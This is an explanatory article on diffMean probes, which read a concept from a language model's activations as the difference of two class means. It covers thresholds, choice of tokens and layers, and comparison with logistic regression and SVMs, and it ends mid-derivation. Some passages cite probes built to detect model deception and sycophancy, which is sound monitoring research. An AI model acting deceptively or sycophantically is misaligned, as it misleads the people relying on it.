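# The diffMean probe: reading a concept from a language model's activations with the difference of two class means

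## What is a diffMean probe?

A diffMean probe measures how strongly a concept, such as truth, flattery or rhetorical intent, shows in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. To build one, a researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, averages the activations over each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. A new text's score depends on how far its activations point in that direction. "DiffMean" is short for "difference in means". The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained models.

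### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and say it contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

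An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. A 40-token question in a 60-layer model produces 2,400 activations in the residual stream, so representing the whole question with a single vector means choosing one or combining several. Researchers usually choose the activation at the last token, because attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, lets that position collect information from all the tokens before it. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations of all the tokens. The layer is a separate choice, and researchers commonly try many.

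### Concepts as directions

A vector of 5,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a weighting of the numbers. Linear probes are useful to the extent that some of these directions correspond to concepts a person would recognise. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) suggest that word vectors from 2013 did much to popularise this idea. In those vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from each female word to its male counterpart.

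The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, looks false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but success with one concept in one model is poor evidence about other concepts or models. Results also depend heavily on how the experimenter frames the concept. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that distinguished black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

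This matters for diffMean because subtracting two averages always yields a vector, even if the model has no direction for the concept. If the positive examples formed a ring centred on the negative examples, the difference between the two averages would be close to zero, even though the classes would be easy to tell apart on a plot.

### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the name "probes" to simple classifiers that they trained on the separate layers of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers at many different places, since a probe takes a reading without changing the network. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe consists of a direction and, if it is used to give a yes-or-no answer, a threshold. Its score for an activation is the dot product of the activation and the direction, which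 is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

Most linear probes get their direction by training, that is, by adjusting it until some measure of error on labelled examples is as small as possible. Two kinds serve as the usual comparison for diffMean:

- Logistic regression converts each score into a probability that the example has the concept. Training adjusts the direction until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.
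- A linear support vector machine (SVM) places a flat boundary between the two classes with as wide a margin on either side as it can. Where the classes overlap, it tolerates some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a cost.

### The diffMean rule

A diffMean probe takes the average activation of the examples with the concept, subtracts the average activation of the examples without it, and scores any new activation by its dot product with that difference. In symbols, with μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages and h for a new activation:

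$$\delta = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \delta \cdot h$$

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to questions from Twitter and Reddit. Some were rhetorical, like "Who would ever agree with this?", and others asked for information, like "When does the library close?" Here μ₊ is the mean activation for the rhetorical questions and μ₋ is the mean for the informational ones. A high score means that a new question's activation lies towards the rhetorical mean along δ.

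δ contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the rhetorical questions in the sample also happen to be angrier, or longer, then anger and length go into the direction along with rhetoric. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states the condition in general terms: the difference approximately isolates the target concept when the other components of the activations have similar means in both groups.

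Yao and colleagues describe the method as a "training-free population-level diffMean probe". "Training-free" means that the researcher computes the direction by subtracting one class mean from the other, without using an optimiser. The method still needs labelled examples, as many as the researcher can reasonably get.

"Population-level" means that there is one direction for the whole labelled set, whereas the king-and-queen vector comes from a single pair of words. Another method, linear artificial tomography, also starts from pairs. It matches up examples at random, takes the difference within each pair, and extracts the main axis along which those differences vary. If each positive example has exactly one negative partner, the average of the paired differences equals δ, so extracting the axis changes the result, but pairing alone does not. The labelled set is still a sample, such as Yao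 and colleagues' 3,200 training questions from Twitter and 384 from Reddit, and a different sample would give a somewhat different δ.

### Where the names come from

The statistics behind the diffMean probe are much older than language models. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that would best separate two species of iris. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, quotes the criterion that the gap between the species' means should be as large as possible relative to the spread within a species.

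The flowers give a small example of a diffMean direction. Using the averages that Mardia gives, the mean for *Iris versicolor* minus the mean for *Iris setosa* is 0.93 cm in sepal length, −0.66 cm in sepal width, 2.80 cm in petal length and 1.08 cm in petal width, and these four differences make up the direction. Fisher's criterion also corrects for how the measurements vary, singly and together, among flowers of the same species. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, Fisher (1938) said that the corrected function discriminates between classes better than any other linear function. Statisticians now call the corrected method linear discriminant analysis, and a diffMean probe is the same method without the correction.

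In work on language models, the term "mass-mean" came first. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to its activations as it ran. They computed the vector by subtracting the average activation of false answers from the average activation of true ones, and called the method "Mass Mean Shift". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then used the same subtraction to build a classifier. They called this "mass-mean probing" and offered it as an optimisation-free alternative to logistic regression.

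However, Marks and Tegmark used that name for two probes. One is the plain difference δ. The other includes Fisher's correction, and they used it only for new data from the same source as the examples. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID), hence the label "IID mass-mean". A reader who sees "mass-mean" alone has to check which direction the author computed.

The spelling "DiffMean" appears in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting concepts in a model and of steering the model towards them. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used the same name for the directions they computed for flattery and for agreement with a user's false claims. Usage still varies. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses "DiM" for the plain difference and "IID-MM" for the corrected one.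 *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats mass-mean, difference-in-means and "DIM" as one method and describes its probes as "trained", although the training consists only of taking averages. Some authors also rescale δ to length one, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and so doesn't change the order of the examples.

### Four measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two rhetorical questions score 5 and 2, and two informational ones score 3 and 1, the rhetorical question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1, and 2 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

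Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths. The cosine is 1 between (1, 0) and (3, 0), about 0.71 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. In a space of many dimensions, unlike in two, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The typical size of the cosine between them is about 0.125 in 64 dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.5 between two probes is therefore much larger than expected by chance, but the probes' directions are still 60 degrees apart.

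Spearman correlation measures how similarly two probes rank the same examples. If one probe ranks four questions A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, the correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

Jaccard overlap measures how well two rankings agree on a chosen part, often the top. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If one probe's top three questions are A, B and C and another's are B, C and D, they share two of the four questions, so the overlap is 0.5. Yao and colleagues compare the top 20% and the bottom 20% of each ranking. At that setting, two unrelated rankings of a long list would overlap by about 0.11, which is the baseline for their results.

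### Separation, agreement and use

People who say that a probe "works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

People who say that a diffMean probe works may mean that it separates the classes, which AUROC measures on examples not used to compute the direction. A high AUROC is less impressive when the concept is something the model itself does. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a paper on models under conflicting instructions, points out that a model able to produce both outcomes must encode the difference between them somewhere. Chance is also not always the right baseline. In the same paper, a classifier that saw only descriptive labels for each prompt, such as the type of constraint, and no activations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.80.

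They may mean that it finds the same thing as another probe. Equal AUROC does not establish this. For example, two probes might both score each of four rhetorical questions above all four informational ones, giving each probe a perfect AUROC of 1. If the second probe reverses the first probe's order within each class, the Spearman correlation between their scores is 0.52, and they share none of their top two questions. Either probe would work as a classifier, but a researcher reading the highest-scoring questions to learn what the model treats as most rhetorical would get a different answer from each.

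Or they may mean that the model's later layers use the direction, so that changing the activations along it changes what the model writes. Scoring a probe can't settle this, because reading the activations doesn't change them. The standard test is steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes the output. Marks and Tegmark did this with their truth directions to see whether the model would start to label false statements as true. Wu and colleagues grade detection and steering separately. Yao and colleagues, who mostly study separation and ranking, warn that a concept can be linearly separable without being linearly controllable.

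## How is the direction computed, and why does that need no training?

Computing a diffMean direction takes labelled examples, one run of the model over each, and a little arithmetic. Most of the decisions that affect the result come before or after the arithmetic: which examples to use, which activations to read, and how high a score must be to count the concept as present.

### Collecting and splitting the examples

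The researcher gathers positive examples, which have the concept, and negative ones, which lack it, and sets some of each aside before computing anything. A probe usually does better on the examples that produced it than on new ones, so testing it on the same examples would overstate its accuracy. Yao and colleagues computed their directions from training questions only, chose among versions of the trained probes with a validation set, and reported results for a test set. Researchers with fewer examples often use cross-validation instead. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, called folds, and hold out each fold in turn while computing the direction from the other four.

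Splitting examples at random is unsafe when several of them are made from the same question or problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, then used a language model to rewrite both versions in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. It kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, because a probe tested on a question from its training set might do well just because the question was familiar. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) likewise kept all of a model's attempts at one programming problem in the same fold.

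Some researchers build their examples as matched pairs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for a deception direction using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They read activations only from the words of the fact, which were identical in both versions. Whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction, so δ contains only the effect of the instruction. That effect could be an intention to deceive, as the design assumes, or partly a trace of the word "deceptive".

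### Running the model

The researcher runs the model once over each example, without changing its weights, and records the activations. A trained probe needs the same runs, so diffMean saves no computation at this stage, but it needs less storage because the researcher can keep a running total for each class and discard the individual activations. For a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, two totals per layer come to 600,000 numbers, regardless of how many examples there are.

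The arithmetic that follows is the same whichever layer and tokens the researcher decides to use.

### Averaging, subtracting and scoring

With n₊ positive examples and n₋ negative ones, the two class means and their difference are

$$\mu_{+} = \frac{1}{n_{+}}\sum_{i \in +} h_i, \qquad \mu_{-} = \frac{1}{n_{-}}\sum_{i \in -} h_i, \qquad \delta = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and there were three positive examples, (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and three negative ones, (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The positive mean is (1, 0) and the negative mean is (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). Each activation's score is then twice its first number.

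| Class | Activation | Score | Answer if scores above 0 count as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (−1, −2) | −2 | no (wrong) |
| Positive | (1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| Positive | (3, 2) | 6 | yes |
| Negative | (−3, −2) | −6 | no |
| Negative | (−1, 0) | −2 | no |
| Negative | (1, 2) | 2 | yes (wrong) |

Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs. The positive scores higher in six, ties in two and scores lower in one. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A threshold of 0 classifies four of the six points correctly, and no score is exactly 0. A different direction, (1, −1), would separate the six points completely.

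### Centring and rescaling

Many researchers first centre the activations by subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from each one. This doesn't change δ, because the same vector is subtracted from both class means and cancels. It also doesn't change the AUROC, because it shifts every score by the same amount. It does affect the threshold. Marks and Tegmark always centred their data and used probes without an intercept (a constant added to every score), so that a score of 0 divided true from false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) combined centring with intercept-free logistic regression.

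After centring, 0 lies halfway between the two classes' average scores only if the classes are equally large. If a share π of the examples is positive, the halfway point is at

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where ‖δ‖², the squared length of δ, is also the gap between the two average scores. About 63% of Yao and colleagues' Reddit questions are rhetorical. In a set with that mix, a threshold of 0 would be too high by about 13% of the gap, and the probe would miss some rhetorical questions that it should catch.

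Centring activations within groups changes the direction. Miglani and colleagues took the mean activation over all attempts at the same problem and subtracted it from each attempt's activation. Harder problems produce more failed attempts, so a plain difference between passing and failing programs points partly from hard problems towards easy ones. Centring within each problem removes that part.

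Wu and colleagues scaled δ to length one, which doesn't change its direction or the order of the scores. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, instead scaled each activation to length one before computing the difference. This can change both the direction and the order of the scores, since an activation can no longer get a high score by being long. They found that it improved accuracy marginally.

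### Setting a threshold

The simplest rule is to put the threshold midway between the two classes' average scores, s̄₊ and s̄₋:

$$\tau = \frac{\bar{s}_{+} + \bar{s}_{-}}{2} = \delta \cdot \frac{\mu_{+} + \mu_{-}}{2}$$

Both *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and Mishra and colleagues use the midpoint. For a plain diffMean probe, it has a simple geometric meaning. Expanding the squared distances from an activation h to the two class means gives

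$$\lVert h - \mu_{-}\rVert^2 - \lVert h - \mu_{+}\rVert^2 = 2\,(\delta \cdot h - \tau)$$

so a score is above the midpoint exactly when the activation is nearer to the positive mean than to the negative one. In the six-point example the average scores are 2 and −2, which is why the table uses a threshold of 0.

The ratio of positive to negative examples affects the threshold but not, on average, the direction. The mean of 100 random positive examples has the same expected value as the mean of 10,000 and is only less precise. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses 5,000 examples of each class, partly to avoid class-imbalance bias in the direction, but the difference between two means doesn't have that bias. The bias can appear if sums replace the means. Von Rütte and colleagues write the direction as the sum of the positive activations minus the sum of the negative ones. This points the same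 way as δ when the classes are equally large, as they were in their data, but with unequal classes the larger one would dominate.

The best threshold can depend heavily on the share of texts that are positive. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold at the midpoint catches 84% of positives while wrongly flagging 16% of negatives. That is decent if half of all texts are positive, but if only 1% are, about 95% of the flagged texts are false alarms. In that case, the threshold with the fewest total errors is 2.3 standard deviations above the midpoint and catches only about 10% of positives.

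Wu and colleagues tested their probes on balanced data and on data with about 1% positives. In each case they chose the threshold that maximised F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positives that the probe flags. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled data with a similar share of positives to the texts the probe will be used on, and a researcher may not have such data.

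### From scores to probabilities

Marks and Tegmark turned scores into probabilities with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For a plain diffMean score, the result may be a poor probability. In the six-point example, σ(2) is 0.88, but only one of the two points that score 2 is positive.

One remedy is to keep the direction and fit a scale a and an intercept b by logistic regression:

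$$p = \sigma(a\,s + b)$$

On the six points, the best fit has b = 0 and a = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. A score of 2 then gives a probability of 2/3, and a score of 6 gives 8/9. Von Rütte and colleagues fitted only the intercept. This shifts the score at which the probability passes one half, but the length of the direction still determines how steeply the probability rises. Fitting only the intercept would have changed nothing on the six points, because the best intercept with a = 1 is also 0.

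Full logistic regression produces an intercept as well as a direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes the intercept as the key advantage of logistic regression over a mean difference, because two of the paper's steering methods use the resulting decision boundary to choose which tokens to alter.

Even fitted probabilities can be badly off. Mishra and colleagues tested their logistic probes on four models and four writing styles, and found an average gap of 0.34 between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of some held-out examples, reduced the gap to 0.14. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase, reduced it only to 0.23, probably because there were few held-out examples. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and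 style still had a gap above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a classifier well calibrated. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. These results are for trained probes, but a raw diffMean score has no fitted scale and is unlikely to do better. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure partly because no threshold carries over from one kind of probe, or one dataset, to another.

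### What "training-free" means

Bajwa and Poesio write that the mass-mean direction "requires no learning and is closed form", meaning that a formula gives it directly. By contrast, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained each logistic probe for 1,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, which gradually reduced the loss (the measure of error). This required choosing the number of steps, their size (a learning rate of 0.001) and the strength of a penalty on large weights (0.1). DiffMean has no loss to minimise, so it needs none of these settings.

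Because diffMean needs no training, the same examples always give the same direction, whereas Bajwa and Poesio trained one of their other probes from three random starting points and averaged the scores. Adding an example only means updating an average. The calculation takes so little compute that a researcher can repeat it many times. Bajwa and Poesio used diffMean to choose a layer for all their probes, computing it for each of 32 layers with five-fold cross-validation, or 160 times for each behaviour they studied.

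Although DiffMean is called "training-free", it still estimates one number from the labelled data for each dimension of the activation, or 2,304 numbers for the model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. Mishra and colleagues call their difference-of-means probe "parameter-free", which is true only in the sense that no optimiser fits the parameters.

A direction with a closed form can still need tuning. The covariance-corrected direction has a closed form, but for activations of 2,304 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* made this manageable by first reducing the activations to 200 numbers, a size someone had to choose. Plain diffMean ignores the covariance, so it doesn't need this setting.

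The researcher still has to choose the layer, the tokens and the threshold, usually by trying several options and comparing their scores on labelled data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats the layer, the tokens and the type of probe as settings to tune, and difference of means is one of the three types. If a researcher tries 30 layers and keeps the best, the data influence the probe through that choice as well as through the averages.

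### Directions from principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) also gives a direction without gradually reducing a loss. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. On its own, PCA does not use the class labels, so it finds the concept only if the concept is the main source of variation.

In the six-point example, both classes are spread out along the diagonal (1, 1), and PCA on all six points gives roughly (0.77, 0.64), which is close to that diagonal. The AUROC is 6/9, against 7/9 for diffMean. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, because the variance is the same along a direction and its opposite. With the opposite sign, the AUROC would be 3/9.

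Applying PCA to differences between paired examples makes use of the concept again, but the result depends on the order within each pair. Pairing the six points in order gives the difference (2, 0) three times. PCA first subtracts the mean, which leaves three zero vectors and no direction to find. If the researcher shuffles the order within each pair, some differences become (−2, 0), and PCA recovers the line through δ, though again without its sign. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, chose the sign by a majority vote of labelled examples, so the method still needed labels.

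PCA keeps only the main axis of variation, so it loses the concept if something else, such as the length or formatting of a program, varies more. DiffMean keeps the concept but mixes it with incidental differences between the classes. Which risk is worse depends on the data, but so far the evidence favours diffMean. Ribeiro and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of programming tasks, varying the prompts, tokens and models, and diffMean was generally better on both sets. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, with 500 concepts for each of four model layers, diffMean had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for PCA on the positive examples and 0.71 for linear artificial tomography, which applies PCA to random pairs.

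### Choosing the tokens

A researcher who uses mean pooling can average the activations and then score the result, or score each token and then average the scores. The two are equivalent, because the dot product is linear:

$$\delta \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta \cdot h_t$$

The second version has the advantage of showing which words raised the score. How the researcher computes the class means also matters. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of all the positive texts, so a 100-token text counted ten times as much as a 10-token one. Pooling each text first gives every text the same weight.

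Yao and colleagues compared the last token with mean pooling in two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the early layers, diffMean did about equally well with either, at an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better and reached about 0.8. This fits with how information from the rest of the text builds up at the last position over several layers. Mean pooling was also less stable from layer to layer, particularly on the Reddit questions, which have more surrounding text.

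They then tried averaging over only the last 5 or 10 tokens, or over only the question's tokens. On the Twitter questions, these options were often as good as the last token, and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On the Reddit questions, they were less stable and often worse, especially in Qwen. The last token was therefore a reasonable choice for this study, though not the best one in every case.

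Other studies show that the best choice depends on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token and mean pooling on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B:

- For sycophancy, the examples were one-line replies to a user's claim, such as that Bishkek is in Germany. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. The last-token diffMean probe was the best of five, with an AUROC of 0.98 on similar examples and 0.88 on a new topic, and the mean-pooled probes came last.
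- For high stakes, the question was whether a conversation could have serious consequences, and the evidence was spread over the whole text. On real conversations, mean pooling gave diffMean an AUROC of 0.74, and the last-token probes reached only 0.69.
- For deception, mean pooling was better on examples like the training data (1.00 against 0.95). On two new datasets combined, the last token gave diffMean its better result, 0.70.

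In the high-stakes data, Bajwa and Poesio also excluded the formatting markers that separate the turns of a conversation. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes, so including them had diluted the average.

Even for the same concept, the best choice can differ between datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues used a direction for correct code to pick the right program out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, averaging over the whole program gave 71–77% accuracy across four models, and the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, the last token gave 65–75% and averaging gave 50–64%. A researcher could not have predicted from the concept alone which option would work better.

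Knowing the concept sometimes helps in choosing which tokens to use. Von Rütte and colleagues used the first 16 tokens of a model's reply, because refusal or compliance tends to be clear from the start (for example, "Sorry, I cannot"). Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main patterns in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

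Yao and colleagues also reduced each activation to its first 64 principal components before computing most of their directions. For diffMean, this discards the part of δ outside those 64 dimensions. Compared with using the full activations, the reduction changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point in every model and layer they tested. They argue that later components can add little because the 64th accounts for well under 1% of the variance. This argument is weaker evidence than the comparison, because there are thousands of later components and their small contributions could add up.

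### Choosing the layer

The middle layers usually work well, and the exact choice often matters little. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes for one of the datasets stayed within 0.01 AUROC of their best result from three-eighths of the way up in two of the models, and within 0.03 in a third model. Marks and Tegmark found that their plots of true and false statements looked much the same at any layer from early-middle to late-middle. But the choice can depend on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio's procedure selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

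The usual mistake is to compute the AUROC for every layer on the test set and report the highest. Each measurement has some random error, so the highest of many is likely to be an overestimate. If 30 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would be about 0.84 on average. Real errors are far from independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and every layer is tested on the same examples, so the inflation is normally smaller.

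To avoid it, the researcher chooses the layer on other data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, in which an inner round picks the layer and an outer round tests it on examples not used to choose it. Over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, the layer picked most often was picked only 16 times, which suggests that several layers were about equally good and that chance decided between them.

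Estimates of the inflation vary. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, puts it at 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports a negligible bias from choosing settings, but its test is weak because it compares nested cross-validation with a run whose main setting was fixed in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues found larger gaps. Averaged over models, prompts and token choices, their difference-of-means directions picked the right program on BigCodeBench 56.7% of the time with a layer chosen on validation data, and 61.6% with the best layer in hindsight. On HumanEval the figures were 52.8% and 61.7%. They used a tenth of the tasks for validation, only about 16 for HumanEval, so a noisy choice of layer probably explains part of the larger gap there.

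Even a small inflation of the score can matter when two methods are close. Miglani and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.842 for a diffMean probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests, and 0.838 for a simple measure of the model's own confidence. They chose the probe's layer using the same scores they report, from 95 programs for 19 problems, and acknowledge this as a limitation. The choice of layer could easily account for the probe's lead of 0.004. Mishra and colleagues also used the test set to pick the best layer for each model and writing style. In their main results, a change of style lowered their trained probes' AUROC by 0.095 on average, but the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 under different rules for choosing the layer.

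The data used to choose the layer should also resemble the data on which the probe will be used. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues computed directions from pairs of programs that differed only by a small inserted bug. When they also used such pairs to choose the layer, the direction picked the right BigCodeBench program 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they used actual BigCodeBench candidates to choose the layer, accuracy rose to 32.9%.

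## How do logistic regression and a linear SVM arrive at a different direction?

Logistic regression and a linear SVM choose the direction that minimises a loss on the labelled examples. With a very strong penalty on large weights, logistic regression gives the diffMean direction δ, and so does the SVM if the classes are equally large. As the penalty weakens, the direction usually turns away from δ to cancel variation unrelated to the concept.

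### The two losses

Give each example a label yᵢ, which is +1 if the example has the concept and −1 if it lacks it. A probe with weights w and intercept b gives the example the score w·hᵢ + b. The example's margin is its score times its label, so a positive margin means that the score is on the correct side of zero:

$$m_i = y_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The two methods minimise

$$L_{\text{logistic}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{SVM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

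The logistic loss falls as the predicted probability of the correct label rises. For a single example, the loss is 2.13 at a margin of −2, 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. It never reaches zero, so every example has some influence on the direction, but examples with large positive margins have very little.

The SVM uses hinge loss, which falls as an example's margin rises and reaches 0 at a margin of 1. At the same three margins, the loss is 3, 1 and 0. Once an example's margin is above 1, it no longer affects the direction.

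The last term in each formula is the L2 penalty, and λ sets its strength. In the SVM, the penalty widens the gap between the points that score −1 and those that score +1, because that gap is 2/‖w‖ and grows as the weights shrink. In logistic regression, the penalty stops the weights from growing without limit when the training examples are separable, since scaling up w would otherwise keep reducing the loss.

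### Why a strong penalty gives the diffMean direction

Start with all the weights at zero, so that every example has the same score, b. The logistic loss is then lowest when b gives every example a probability equal to π, the share of positive examples. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, is the average of (pᵢ − tᵢ)hᵢ. Here pᵢ is the predicted probability, and tᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Setting every pᵢ to π gives

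$$\nabla = \pi\big(\pi\mu_{+} + (1-\pi)\mu_{-}\big) - \pi\mu_{+} = -\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$$

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so its first step goes exactly along δ.

A strong penalty has the same effect. At the minimum, λw equals the negative gradient of the unpenalised loss. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and the gradient stays close to the value above, so w is approximately π(1−π)δ/λ, which points in the direction of δ.

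For hinge loss with balanced classes, every margin is 0 at the start, so every example contributes to the gradient with equal weight and the gradient is −δ/2. With unequal classes, the best intercept moves to +1 or −1, whichever gives every example in the larger class zero loss. Under a strong penalty, the SVM direction then generally differs from δ, because it runs between the smaller class's mean and a weighted mean of the larger class, with the weights chosen to bring the two as close together as possible.

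The result for logistic regression also depends on the intercept and the optimiser. If the researcher leaves out the intercept and the classes are unequal in size, the larger class dominates the first gradient. Centring the activations on their overall mean restores the gradient to −π(1−π)δ for any mix of classes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam's first step from zero moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down, so it keeps only the signs of δ's entries.

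How strong a penalty is depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect on the direction as dividing the penalty by 100. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty of 10⁻³ for logistic probes on models from three families. Without rescaling, the same penalty could be stronger for one model than for another.

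### How further training turns the direction

In the six-point example, the positive examples are (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), the negative examples are (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2), and δ = (2, 0). Logistic regression without a penalty, starting from zero with a step size of 1, first moves to w = (0.5, 0). The positive example (−1, −2) then has a margin of −0.5, and (3, 2) has a margin of 1.5.

In the next gradient, each example is multiplied by one minus the probability the probe assigns to its correct label. This factor is 0.62 for (−1, −2), 0.38 for (1, 0) and 0.18 for (3, 2), and the mirror-image negative examples get the same values. The step therefore depends on the difference between weighted means instead of plain ones, and the examples the probe gets wrong count most. The second step adds (0.10, −0.29), which brings the probe's weights to (0.60, −0.29), and their cosine similarity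 with δ falls from 1 to 0.90.

The weight on the second number is negative, even though that number has the same average in both classes. The second number shows how far along the diagonal an example lies. The first number also rises along the diagonal, so subtracting the second from it removes that variation.

With more steps, the direction approaches (1, −1), which gives every positive example a score of 1 and every negative example a score of −1. This is also the direction of the SVM that allows no example inside the margin. The two methods agree because logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction when the classes are separable. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues for this result.

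For the SVM, the direction at each penalty strength can be worked out exactly:

| Penalty λ | SVM direction | Cosine with δ | AUROC on the six points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (7, −4) | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.4 or less | (1, −1) | 0.71 | 1 |

When λ is 3 or more, no margin exceeds 1, so every example still has equal weight and the SVM direction is exactly that of δ.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some linear probe can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of a few hundred training examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction will work on new ones.

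### Gaussian classes with unlimited data

Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that both have the same within-class covariance Σ. Bayes' rule then gives the log odds that an activation h belongs to the positive class:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid h)}{P(-\mid h)} = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

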